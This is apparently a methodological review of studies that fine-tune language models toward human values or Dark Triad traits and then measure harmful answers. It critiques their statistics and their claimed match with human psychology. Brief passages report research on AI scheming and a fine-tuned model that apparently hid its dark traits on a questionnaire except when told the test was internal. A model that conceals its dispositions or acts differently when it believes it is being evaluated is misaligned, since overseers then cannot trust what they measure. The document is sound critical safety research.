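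The comparison lacks a control model trained on the same arguments without a value profile, for instance with "I would say" and "I would not say" assigned at random. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the extra toxicity comes from the values and how much from practice in arguing about divisive issues.

The format of the training may also affect how models respond to harmful requests. Choi and colleagues print eight answers to illustrate links between particular values and harms, and five start with "Because". A model that has learned to supply reasons will also supply one when someone asks why people of some nationality always smell, and so accept the insult. This habit would affect all 154 models about equally, so it could raise their average harmfulness but not explain the differences between them.

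### Did the starting model have safety training?

Meta released Llama-2 in a base version, which continues text, and a chat version with safety training. Choi and colleagues write only that they used the "vanilla" model, but it was almost certainly the base version. Before any fine-tuning, its answers got the worst possible score on 65% of requests in the adult content category, 51% in political campaigning and 40% in deception. One of the answers quoted in the paper also begins in the middle of a sentence, as a continuation would.

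Using a base model makes the toxicity result easier to interpret, because a base model has no trained refusals to lose. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and any resulting increase in toxicity would look like an effect of the values.

Results for a base model may not carry over to the chatbots people use. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models to express a particular value and also prompted them to express it. When the value was deception, base models expressed deception more than any other value. Models that had already been instruction-trained mostly expressed transparency and accountability, and deception was not among their top five.

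### Which values went with which harms

The other two tests consist of harmful requests. The first has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. The second has 700 requests in 14 categories, and GPT-4o marked each answer as harmful or not. The models could write at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so the scores reflect how an answer starts more than whether it would help a criminal.

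For each category, Choi and colleagues related the harmfulness of the 154 models to their values by ordinary least squares regression, which picks the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. With all ten values in one equation, it looks like this:

$$h_m = \beta_0 + \sum_{v=1}^{10}\beta_v\, x_{m,v} + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $h_m$ is the share of model $m$'s answers that are harmful, $x_{m,v}$ is the model's target rating for value $v$, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the part of $h_m$ that the values don't explain. A positive $\beta_v$ means that models with a higher target rating for value $v$ gave harmful answers more often.

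The researchers don't state whether they used one equation like this or a separate one for each value. The difference matters because a profile with high stimulation may also have low security, and a separate equation for stimulation would attribute the effects of both to stimulation.

| Value | More harmful answers on | Less harmful answers on |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
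| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violation |
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Security | | Tailored financial advice |

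The paper discusses no links for benevolence or tradition. Some of the signs in the table match the human findings, but others, such as the one for universalism and deception, don't.

Ten values and 25 categories give 250 coefficients, and the researchers discuss about 20 of them. If values made no difference, about 12 or 13 of the 250 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and they mention no correction for this. The strongest links are probably real, but some of the weaker ones may well be noise.

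### Telling models to disregard a value

If a value causes harmful answers, suppressing it should make them less harmful. Choi and colleagues tested this on the three strongest positive links in the 330-request set. For each one, they took the 11 models built around the linked value (one extreme profile and ten respondents) and added an instruction to "disregard this value in this particular context". They compared this with a general instruction to be helpful, honest and safe. These are the average scores, where 5 is the most harmful:

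| Harm (value to disregard) | Model | No instruction | Safety instruction | Value instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | Original | 4.31 | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.81 |
| | Value-conditioned | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception (universalism) | Original | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.09 |
| | Value-conditioned | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | Original | 3.94 | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.33 |
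| | Value-conditioned | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

The value instruction reduced harm by 0.74 to 1.65 points in the value-conditioned models, more than the safety instruction did in all three cases. It reduced harm by less than 0.4 points in the original model.

The researchers also tried the instructions on three newer models without value training (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 7B). The value instruction lowered the average score in all nine combinations of model and harm, by 0.07 to 0.52 points, though the smallest drop was not statistically significant. The safety instruction worked better in seven of the nine. In Llama-3.1, the value instruction hardly changed how often answers got the worst score. For political campaigning, that share rose from 52% to 55%.

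Choi and colleagues argue that these results support the links between values and harms. But they report no test with an unrelated value, such as telling the self-direction models to disregard tradition. Asking a model to disregard something in a particular context may itself signal that the question is sensitive, which would explain why such requests also worked on models without value training.

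The larger drops in harmful output from the fine-tuned models seem to favor the researchers' account. But the safety instruction, which names no value, also worked better on those models than on the original one. Perhaps the fine-tuned models respond more to any instruction. A better test would tell the models to disregard each of the ten values in turn, for every type of harm. If the researchers' account is right, disregarding the value linked to a harm should reduce that harm the most, and disregarding a value with a negative link should make the answers worse.

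Without any instruction, the value-conditioned models scored slightly lower than the original Llama-2 on all three harms, even though the researchers had picked them for the values most strongly linked to those harms. A positive coefficient therefore means that a model was more harmful than other value-conditioned models, not that its values made it more harmful than the original. The claim that value-conditioned models are less safe in general rests mainly on the sentence-completion tests.

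### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, which would mean training a newer model on Schwartz's values and giving it similar harmful requests. Arora and colleagues used the most similar requests, but they trained models on values such as empathy, honesty and creativity because they consider Schwartz's values a poor fit for chatbots. They trained eight models from three families with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in each pair, in this case the one that expresses the value. Then they gave the models 500 harmful instructions.

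With the value also in the prompt, models refused more often after training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often after training for violence or deception. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence. Schwartz's definition of self-direction includes creating, so this result loosely fits the link between self-direction and sexual content. But training for violence may have had a smaller effect only because it hardly worked. It used only 637 training pairs, compared with 30,779 for creativity, and the resulting models expressed violence in fewer than 4% of their answers to ordinary writing prompts.

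Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, also used Schwartz's values but measured different behavior. They trained Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B to rate statements about one value at 1 and all other statements as before. They also trained a copy of each model on the same statements with no ratings changed, a kind of control that Choi and colleagues' design lacks.

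One of their tests uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. GPT-4o labeled each post with a value and the verdict expected from someone who cares less about that value. The score is the rise in the probability of this verdict minus the rise in the probability of the opposite one, so a shift of 10 percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one counts as 20%. The average score was 18.5% for Qwen3, 10.6% for Llama-3.1 and 5.1% for Falcon3. Of the seven values with enough posts, five shifted verdicts as expected in all three models. Power did so clearly only in Llama-3.1, and conformity did not do so clearly in any model.

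The problem with conformity came partly from the wording of the statements about it. About three quarters of them contained words such as "follow" or "obey". Rewriting them to describe actions rather than restraint turned the average shift from negative to positive in all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements to describe restraint lowered Qwen3's score from 14.6% to −11.8%. If wording alone can reverse a value's effect, coefficients from one set of 8,000 arguments may reflect the wording of those arguments as much as the values.

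Nie and colleagues also had the models play text-based games that record unethical acts. Models trained to value achievement less committed fewer violations in all three cases. They also scored fewer points, so the drop in violations may reflect less effort to win. But in Choi and colleagues' experiment, higher achievement went with less hate speech and sexual content. Whether a value goes with more or less bad behavior seems to depend heavily on the task. Lowering the value placed on power had mixed effects, and in Llama-3.1 both violations and power-seeking rose.

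Raising a value to 6 changed the Reddit verdicts much less than lowering it to 1, probably because the models already rated most values highly. This makes the extreme profiles harder to interpret, since most of them raise one value and lower nine. A model conditioned on stimulation may behave as it does mainly because benevolence, conformity and other values were lowered.

Training on one value can also move others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, had models rate actions in everyday scenarios before and after prompting or fine-tuning. For each pair of Schwartz values, they correlated the shifts across samples, and they combined the table of correlations, $R$, into a single number:

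$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations. A typical result was 0.12. Including each value's perfect correlation with itself would make the result at least 1, so the published figures presumably exclude those self-correlations. If so, 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between the shifts in two different values, which is very weak.

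However, Chen and Shen fine-tuned only one small model, Qwen3-4B. When they trained it to value power less using ordinary fine-tuning, the kind Choi and colleagues used, its score moved by at most 0.03 in the intended direction on a scale from −1 to 1. Early in training, the score moved 0.08 in the wrong direction. Because this training barely changed the value it targeted, we can't tell from it how much everything else would change under stronger training.

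Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied such side effects in newer models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They trained each copy of Olmo-3 or Qwen-3 on a single value from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, then measured how closely it followed the other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values was a much better predictor (up to 0.45). The result is a reason to distrust any explanation that infers a model's behavior directly from the definition of the value it was trained on, although the study didn't test Schwartz's values.

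## How well the human findings explain the value results

Choi and colleagues discuss 20 links between a value and a type of harm and offer a psychological explanation for nearly all of them. They conclude that the models' links agree with established findings about people. But they chose the explanations after seeing the coefficients, so each one needs checking against the human research behind it.

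In the table, "cited" marks a finding that the researchers use to support a link. Where they cite nothing, the fourth column gives what other human studies found.

| Value | Type of harm | Sign in models | Human finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Tailored financial advice | − | Cited: less tax evasion, bribery and insurance fraud | Fits |
| Hedonism | Physical harm | + | Cited: more delinquency and risky behavior. No clear link with violence in Duisburg | Fits most studies |
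| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse | + | Cited: more delinquency in general | Plausible, but no direct evidence |
| Hedonism | Political campaigning | + | Cited: less acceptance of legal norms | Loose |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | + | More approval of violence | Roughly fits |
| Power | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violation | − | More approval of violence and cheating | Reversed |
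| Stimulation | Discrimination | + | Cited: more risk-taking online | Loose |
| Stimulation | Illegal activity | − | More violence and white-collar crime | Reversed |
| Universalism | Deception | + | Less approval of cheating, less fraud | Reversed |
| Universalism | Political campaigning | + | Cited: more political activism | Loose |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | + | Cited: little link with political activism | Not supported |
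| Achievement | Hate speech | − | Cited: almost no link with violence | Barely supported |
| Achievement | Sexual content | − | Cited: weaker students start having sex earlier | Loose |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | + | Cited: sex for one's own gratification is more satisfying | Different concept |

### The links that fit

The human findings fit the value results most closely for security. The researchers cite *Basic human values and white-collar crime* for the finding that people who value security commit less financial crime, and some of the requests in the financial category are for help with such crimes. When asked how to fake an insurance claim, a security model advised against it "because of the risk involved".

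Several findings in humans support the hedonism result. Borg and colleagues found that hedonism was one of the two best positive predictors of delinquency, and Blickle found more of it among white-collar offenders. The main exception is the null result in Duisburg. None of this research is about sexual content or child abuse, though. The physical harm category also includes self-harm, for which the researchers cite one study in which people who enjoy pain or discomfort rated hedonism as more important, and another in which teenagers who became less pleasure-seeking were more likely to stop hurting themselves. The researchers say the link between hedonism and self-harm needs more thought.

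The results for hate speech resemble the Duisburg results. Models that valued power more produced more hate speech, and models that valued achievement more produced less. The two values are neighbors on the circle, but in Duisburg they also had opposite signs for approval of violence (0.23 for power and −0.07 for achievement). However, Seddig and Davidov define violence as an intentional act that causes physical harm, and count mocking and name-calling as aggression but not violence, so their measures don't cover hate speech. The figure for achievement is also tiny, and achievement's correlation with violent behavior was −0.01, so the Duisburg results are weak evidence that achievement goes with less violence.

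### The reversals

Power has seven links, the most in the table, and five have the wrong sign. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the arguments they used for training. People who argue from power often say that society must prevent violence, so a model trained on such arguments may treat violence as a threat to its authority. The researchers explain the result for stimulation similarly. One debate in the data is about entrapment, where police lure someone into committing a crime, and both sides are strict toward criminals.

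Both explanations are plausible, and the researchers deserve credit for looking at the arguments. But they use the content of the arguments to explain only the links with an unexpected sign, and they attribute the rest to psychology without an independent way to tell which is which. If the content of the arguments can lead a power model to generate condemnations of violence, it can also lead a security model to generate warnings about financial risk, and then the match with human criminals would be a coincidence.

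They call the link between universalism and deception hard to explain, and suggest that the models may have believed that deceiving people served a greater good. Feldman and colleagues similarly speculate that universalism may not stop people from acting unethically against those who seem to be harming the world, such as companies that damage the environment. This would help explain the link if the requests were about deceiving polluters. But the usage policy behind the test lists fraud, spam, fake reviews and impersonation under deception, and these rarely serve a good cause. People who score higher on universalism also tend to be less accepting of unethical acts, with a correlation of −0.20. In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, training for positive values made models safer overall, so it is less likely that kind models have a general tendency to deceive.

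### The loose matches

To explain why achievement models produced less sexual content, the researchers cite Schvaneveldt and colleagues (2001), who studied teenagers' schooling and the age at which they first had sex. An earlier thesis with nearly the same title, *Academic Goals, Achievement, and Age at First Sexual Intercourse*, used a national survey that followed American children from 1976 to 1987. It suggests that having sex might turn teenagers against community standards such as doing well at school. *Sex and Education* followed 1,321 eighth- and ninth-graders and found no overall relationship between first intercourse and grades. Even if the relationship were solid, it would link teenagers' school performance to their sexual behavior, whereas the model result links valuing success to writing sexual content.

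The support for self-direction seems to depend on a term used in two senses. The researchers cite Jodouin and colleagues (2018), who asked couples to keep daily diaries about sex. According to a summary on the website The 3 sex*, self-directed motives (having sex for one's own benefit) may matter more to sexual satisfaction than other-directed ones (having it for a partner's). Schwartz's self-direction means independent thought and action, so the self-directed motives in the diary study are, if anything, closer to hedonism.

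To explain the link between stimulation and discrimination, the researchers cite a study of risky behavior online and reason that people who seek excitement may also endorse attacks on others. The Duisburg survey would have been better support, since respondents who valued stimulation more also approved more of violence. But in the researchers' example, a model asked why French people smell of cheese replied that they come from the same region as Roquefort, an answer that is prejudiced but shows little sign of seeking excitement.

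Political campaigning, where requests include writing inflammatory fundraising emails, shows most clearly how freely the researchers could choose their explanations. Three values were associated with more harmful answers, and the researchers explain each one differently. They suggest that hedonism models comply because the requests are unethical, and that universalism models comply because campaigning resembles activism, which Vecchione and colleagues (2015) found to be more common among people who value universalism. The same study found little link between activism and conformity, so for conformity the researchers drop the comparison with activism and suggest that conformists attack outsiders to strengthen their own group. If conformity had been associated with less harmful answers, the researchers could have used the activism study to explain that too.

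### Counting the signs

Taking all the predictions from one human source limits this freedom. The meta-analysis by Feldman and colleagues gives a clear sign for every value except self-direction, which leaves 19 of the 20 links. Eight of them have the same sign in models as in people: all four for hedonism, two for power, and one each for security and stimulation. Tossing a coin for each link would give 9.5 matches on average.

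This count is crude, because people's attitudes toward cheating are an imperfect guide to hate speech and political campaigning may not be antisocial. But the result doesn't depend much on these choices. Without political campaigning, 7 of 16 signs match. Without hedonism and achievement, on which human studies disagree, 4 of 13 match. So the explanations cover nearly all the links, but the signs match the human data only about as often as they would by chance.

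### Explanations chosen after the result

A post-hoc explanation is one that researchers choose after they know the result, and they could have chosen a different one if the result had been different. Researchers can reasonably use such explanations to find ideas, but not as evidence, because a result can't test an idea that someone picked to fit it.

The worst form of post-hoc explanation is presenting it as if it had been a prediction all along, which Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, called "hypothesizing after the results are known". Choi and colleagues don't do this, since they say they are using psychology to explain their correlations and never claim to have predicted them. But they then describe the correlations as aligning with psychological studies, which makes it sound as if the models passed a test.

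Selective citation makes such an alignment easier to find. Suppose each link has three relevant human studies, and each study has an even chance of agreeing with the sign in the models. The chance that at least one agrees is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. A researcher who cites only the studies that agree could therefore find support for 17 or 18 of 20 links, even if human psychology had nothing to do with the results.

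The literature on values offers plenty of conflicting findings to choose from. Feldman and colleagues reviewed earlier work on unethical behavior and found that some studies linked achievement values to more of it and others to less. Only 5 of the 17 studies they reviewed used Schwartz's theory. Choi and colleagues cite the white-collar crime study to support their result for security. But when they discuss why universalism models deceived more and power models less, they don't mention that study's most consistent findings, which are in the opposite direction.

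Flexible analysis causes a related problem. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments with no real effect in which the researcher could make four common choices, such as which of two outcomes to report and when to stop collecting data. The researcher found a significant effect in about 61% of cases instead of the nominal 5%. The regressions on the value-conditioned models allow similar choices, such as whether to use one equation for all values or ten separate ones, and whether to measure harm by the average score or by the share of answers with the worst score. Nothing suggests that Choi and colleagues tried several versions and picked the best, but readers can't tell how much the signs of the coefficients depend on the version they used.

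Psychologists have the same habit. Feldman and colleagues also studied 1,024 Facebook users and estimated from the wording of their status updates how likely they were to be dishonest. People who valued openness to change seemed slightly more dishonest ($r = 0.08$). In the experiment with the two-cent bonus, however, openness had predicted less cheating in a regression. The researchers explained that dishonesty on Facebook can make a life look more exciting, while cheating on a survey takes away the challenge of doing it well. Both explanations could be true, but if openness can raise or lower dishonesty depending on the situation, researchers need a rule for telling in advance which effect to expect.

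Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticize similar reasoning in research on AI "scheming", where a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, and warn against attributing too many human traits to other agents, relying on anecdotes, and working without a strong theory. In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" in front of a swan. Some researchers thought she had invented a name for it, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace pointed out that she might just have signed for the water and then for the bird.

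Choi and colleagues print eight answers to illustrate their explanations. At one answer per request, their 154 models wrote 158,620 answers to the 1,030 harmful requests, so the researchers could have found an example for almost any explanation. The universalism answer is striking because it justifies violence by saying that "everyone should be treated equally". But the achievement answer says only that Mexican immigrants create jobs, and shows no sign of a concern for success. A fairer test would be to draw answers at random, hide which model wrote them, and ask people to guess the value. If the models reason from their values, the guesses should be right much more often than the one in ten expected by chance.

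### How many links chance would produce

If values made no difference, about 12 or 13 of the 250 coefficients would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. The 20 links, if they are all the significant ones, are not many more than that. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 20 or more about 3% of the time. But the tests are correlated, because a profile that is high on one value tends to be low on others, and because the types of harm overlap. For example, both test sets have requests about hate speech, sexual content and child abuse. Correlated tests tend to produce false positives in clusters, so the probability of 20 or more by chance is higher than 3%.

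This doesn't mean that 12 of the 20 links are false. Some coefficients may be too large for chance to be a serious explanation, which a stricter threshold would test. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a link counts only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) is below 0.0002. The milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction is designed to keep the expected share of false links among those accepted at 5%. All 20 would pass it if the weakest had a p-value below 0.004.

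The overlap between the test sets also allows a check without new data. If hedonism makes models more willing to write about child abuse, its coefficient should be positive in both sets. The check would be particularly useful for the set of 330 requests, which has only 30 per category, so a few oddly worded ones could produce a link by themselves.

### Why 154 models are not 154 subjects

The p-values are also valid only if the models are independent. All 154 share Llama-2 and the same 8,000 arguments, so quirks in either may not average out the way differences in people's childhoods, friends and habits tend to in a survey of 154 people.

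They also come in 14 groups of 11, one extreme profile and its ten closest respondents. Models in a group have similar target ratings, so they learn to accept and reject many of the same arguments and pick up the same accidental content. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases such a sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, $m$ is the size of a group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between models in the same group after accounting for their values. Nobody has published $\rho$ for these models. If it were 0.5, the 154 models would provide as much information as about 26 independent models, and the true standard errors would be about 2.4 times as large as the calculated ones. A coefficient calculated to be three standard errors from zero would then be only 1.2 away, which could easily arise by chance. The formula is exact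 only if the value is the same throughout a group, so the actual loss of information is probably somewhat smaller for the same $\rho$.

Even a perfect correction for the groups would leave a deeper problem, which is that the models learned from the same arguments. The researchers attribute the stimulation result to a debate about entrapment in the data. That debate affects every model that values stimulation, so training another thousand models on the same arguments would only measure its effect more precisely. The experiment is therefore closer to a sample of one as evidence of how values affect language models in general. It resembles a study in which one actor plays 154 characters from the same playwright's notes, which could tell us a lot about the actor and the notes but less about people like the characters.

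### The best defense of the explanations

One can defend Choi and colleagues on the grounds that theirs was the first systematic study of how single values relate to particular harms in models. In a first study, it makes sense to look at every combination and suggest reasons for the strongest links. They admit where an explanation is weak, and note that psychology allows more than one interpretation of how values relate to behavior. Their practical advice, that developers should watch for different harms depending on a model's values, doesn't depend on models resembling people.

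A defender could also say that counting signs is too strict, because people's values have different effects in different situations. Feldman and colleagues found no clear link between self-transcendence and a lie that hurt nobody, although self-transcendence goes with less approval of cheating in general. If a value's effect varies like this, we should expect some disagreement between a survey about cheating and a test of chatbot answers.

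This is a good defense of the study as a source of hypotheses. It doesn't support the claim that the results match human psychology, because the more a value's effects depend on the situation, the less a match in any one situation proves. The problems with chance and shared training data also apply to the practical advice. A developer who uses different arguments may find that a different value raises the risk of deception.

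### What the value circle predicts

The predicted wave around Schwartz's value circle is harder to adjust after seeing the results, because it constrains all the values at once. The nine positions used for the Duisburg data include universalism at 0°, conformity at 80°, power at 160°, hedonism at 240°, stimulation at 280° and self-direction at 320°.

Universalism and power are almost opposite values, so if one goes with more deception, the other should go with less. In the models, universalism went with more deception and power with less, which is the reverse of what people show. The two results may therefore be a single result. Choi and colleagues explain them separately (universalism models deceive for the greater good, and power models see deception as a threat), but something that reversed the whole pattern across the values would explain both. The arguments used for training are an obvious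 place to look for it.

Sexual content fits less well. It was positively linked to hedonism and self-direction, and stimulation lies midway between them. Any single wave centered on zero that is positive for both must also be positive for stimulation, and higher there than the average of the other two. The researchers report no link with stimulation. Political campaigning can't fit a wave centered on zero, because such a wave is positive on only half of the circle, and no half contains all three values linked to it (hedonism, universalism and conformity). It would fit only if nearly all values were linked to more campaigning, which would reveal little about any particular value.

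These checks are limited because the wave describes how each value correlates with a behavior on its own, and a regression with all ten values in one equation can produce a different pattern. Feldman and colleagues cite guidelines in which Schwartz warns that including all the values together can give inaccurate results that are impossible to interpret. Schwartz also recommends centering, which means subtracting each person's average rating from their ratings so that only priorities count. Centered ratings add up to zero, so nine of them determine the tenth, and an equation with all ten has no unique solution.

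### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use the human data to set predictions before anyone trains a model. For each type of harm, the researchers would choose the closest human behavior and write down the expected sign of its link with each value. They could use the Duisburg survey for requests about physical violence and the meta-analysis on cheating for fraud. They would leave out sexual content and political campaigning until someone finds human studies that measure something similar. They would also have to list the values for which the human evidence is unclear, so that nobody could later count results for those values as successes.

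Next, the researchers would compare the number of matches with chance by rotating the human pattern around the circle of values. Ten values give ten positions, and the correct one should fit the models' results better than the other nine. This is a stricter test than comparing the matches with coin tosses, because it accounts for the tendency of neighboring values to have the same sign. A single behavior would be weak evidence, since the correct position would come first by luck one time in ten. For two behaviors with separate patterns, the chance of it coming first both times by luck would be one in a hundred.

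The patterns for violence and fraud in people are too similar for this test, so it should also include a harmless lie, like the one about living in the European Union.

The test should also use several base models and several sets of arguments, and treat each combination as one case. This need not take more computing time than the original experiment. Choi and colleagues needed about four hours on a graphics card to train a model on one profile, or about 616 hours for all 154. In roughly the same time, they could have trained models on the 14 extreme profiles for each of 11 combinations, using base models of the same size. If power was associated with less violence in only one or two of the 11, the likely explanation would be the content of those particular arguments, such as calls to prevent violence. If the association appeared in all 11, the reversal would be a fact about language models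 that needs its own explanation.

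## Models fine-tuned on personality traits

People and models are easier to compare when both take the same tests. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured the Dark Triad traits in 318 people, fine-tuned language models toward the same traits, and gave the models some of the tests the people had taken. They conclude that the models' behavior closely mirrored that of antisocial people.

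### The human study

The participants were English speakers aged 19 to 77 who signed up through the survey platform Prolific. They filled in the Short Dark Triad, which has nine statements for each trait, and a 36-item questionnaire with three empathy scales. Cognitive empathy is the ability to tell what others feel, and affective resonance is concern for them. Affective dissonance is an inappropriate reaction, such as joy at someone's pain. The researchers scored dissonance in reverse, so a lower score means more enjoyment of others' suffering.

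Participants also read 20 moral dilemmas and decided whether to endorse a harmful act. In the ten incongruent dilemmas, the harm leads to a better outcome overall, while in the ten congruent ones it is unacceptable even to someone who cares only about outcomes. In each of the six rounds of a deception task, the participant knew how much two options paid and sent a message about them to someone who didn't. Lying earned the participant money at the other person's expense in three rounds, and telling the truth helped the other person at little or no cost in the other three. Participants also played three games about risk and competition. In total, 277 people completed everything.

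The researchers predicted each trait from all the other measures with LASSO, a regression that penalizes large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s score on the trait, $x_{ij}$ is their standardized score on measure $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty shrinks every coefficient and sets the weakest to exactly zero. If two measures contain much of the same information, LASSO may keep one and drop the other, so a zero coefficient doesn't prove that a trait and a behavior are unrelated.

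The researchers tested the fit by predicting the scores of people they had left out of it. The predictions explained about 54% of the variation in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism. For narcissism the figure was −9%, which means that guessing the average for everyone would have been more accurate. The human data are therefore a usable benchmark for psychopathy, a rough one for Machiavellianism, and hardly one at all for narcissism.

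### Training on questionnaire answers

Lulla and colleagues made training data for the models from older personality questionnaires. They used 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, though OpenAI's usage policies barred 20 of the psychopathy statements for its models. Each training example asks the model how it would respond to a statement and gives "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" as the answer, whichever shows more of the trait. The researchers reworded some statements so that half the answers were "agree" and half "disagree", because a model could otherwise have learned simply to agree with everything.

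The researchers fine-tuned seven base models: four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two Gemini models and Llama 3.3 70B. From each base model, they made a Machiavellian, a narcissistic and a psychopathic model, a "dark" model trained on all the statements, and four "light" models trained on the opposite answers. They ran the tests five times on each of the 56 models.

The light models, which serve as a control, averaged 1.89 on the five-point Short Dark Triad, compared with 2.73 for the original models, while every kind of dark training raised the scores. So the effect depends on the content of the training answers, not merely on training with short replies to questionnaires. But the light models can't show whether it matters which dark trait the answers express.

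The training setup also included a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. It described the model as trained to simulate personality profiles and instructed it to emulate the behavior that goes with specific traits. The researchers were testing whether the model would carry a trait over from questionnaires to behavior, so the experiment combined fine-tuning with an instruction to do roughly that.

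### The results side by side

The human columns below give the LASSO coefficients, with 0 where LASSO dropped the measure. The model columns give the change from the original models after training on each trait.

| Measure | People: Mach. | People: narc. | People: psych. | Models: Mach. | Models: narc. | Models: psych. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective dissonance (lower is darker) | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.31 | −2.25 | −1.47 | −1.75 |
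| Cognitive empathy | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.54 | +0.22 |
| Harm, congruent dilemmas (percentage points) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 | +31.7 | +18.0 | +27.9 |
| Harm, incongruent dilemmas (percentage points) | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | +21.6 | +17.9 | +21.0 |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.59 | +0.50 |
| Helpful honesty (out of 3) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.60 | −0.39 |

People with dark traits enjoy others' suffering more, and some of them endorse more harm or tell more selfish lies. Fine-tuning models on dark traits pushed them in the same direction on all these measures. But any training that made a model generally nastier would have the same effect.

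In a closer match, the trait with the largest coefficient for each measure in people would also have the largest effect on that measure when models were trained on it. This was true for cognitive empathy, incongruent dilemmas and selfish lies, but not for the other three measures. With three traits to choose from, chance would produce two matches out of six on average, and three or more about a third of the time.

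Some mismatches between people and models are clear. In people, dissonance is most strongly linked to psychopathy, but Machiavellian training changed it most in models. Endorsing harm in congruent dilemmas was linked to narcissism in people, if to any trait, but narcissistic training had the smallest effect on it. Psychopathic training ranked second of the three on every measure in the table, although the researchers write that psychopathic models, like psychopathic people, showed fewer task-specific behaviors.

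### One general shift

The Short Dark Triad scores show the same lack of specificity. Each row here gives the gains from training on one trait:

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellian | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissistic | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathic | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

On average, a model gained 1.32 points on the trait it was trained on and 1.16 points on each of the other two dark traits. So training on a different dark trait would have produced about seven eighths of that gain. Training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy more than training on psychopathy did.

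The three traits also overlap in people, but much less. Based on the correlations that Paulhus and Williams found, a person who scores one standard deviation above average on one dark trait typically scores a quarter to half of a standard deviation above average on another. For the models, the figure is almost 0.9 standard deviations, if the three scales have similar spreads.

Lulla and colleagues instead say these scores mirror their human data, in which Machiavellianism and psychopathy are more closely related to each other than to narcissism. All the dark models scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they had been trained on, and psychopathy rose most from its baseline. The similarity is real, but they could have described almost any result as mirroring some part of the human data. For example, if each model had scored highest on its own trait, that would have matched the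 human finding that the traits are distinct.

### Shared content

None of the 27 test statements appears in the training data, and Lulla and colleagues take this as evidence that the models generalized rather than memorized. But the training and test questionnaires cover many of the same topics. For example, the Short Dark Triad has statements about feeling embarrassed when complimented and enjoying sex with people one hardly knows, and both have near-copies in the training data.

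The overlap extends to the empathy scales. The psychopathic models learned to deny that they feel guilty when they hurt others or sorry for homeless people. The narcissistic models learned to disagree strongly that people are sometimes hard to understand, which is close to claiming high cognitive empathy. This one training example could partly explain the best trait-specific match in the comparison with people.

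The dilemmas and the deception task are better evidence of generalization because they are less similar to the training data. They still overlap with it somewhat, since the Machiavellian models had already learned to reject the idea that there is no excuse for lying.

Training on behavior can lead to very different questionnaire answers. *ANCHOR* (2026) fine-tuned a large Qwen3 model on 598 malicious responses to everyday situations and then gave it the Short Dark Triad. The model scored low under standard conditions, but about one point higher when told that the test was internal and that it could be honest. The researchers think the model had learned to hide its dark traits, as a malicious person would. The reassurance may instead have hinted that a shocking answer was expected. Either way, a model trained on malicious responses can score low on the questionnaire that Lulla and colleagues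 used to confirm that their training had worked.

### Answers close to chance

Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned models are less useful in general and follow instructions less well, because they overfit to the short answers used in training. Some of the apparent antisocial behavior may therefore just be erratic answering.

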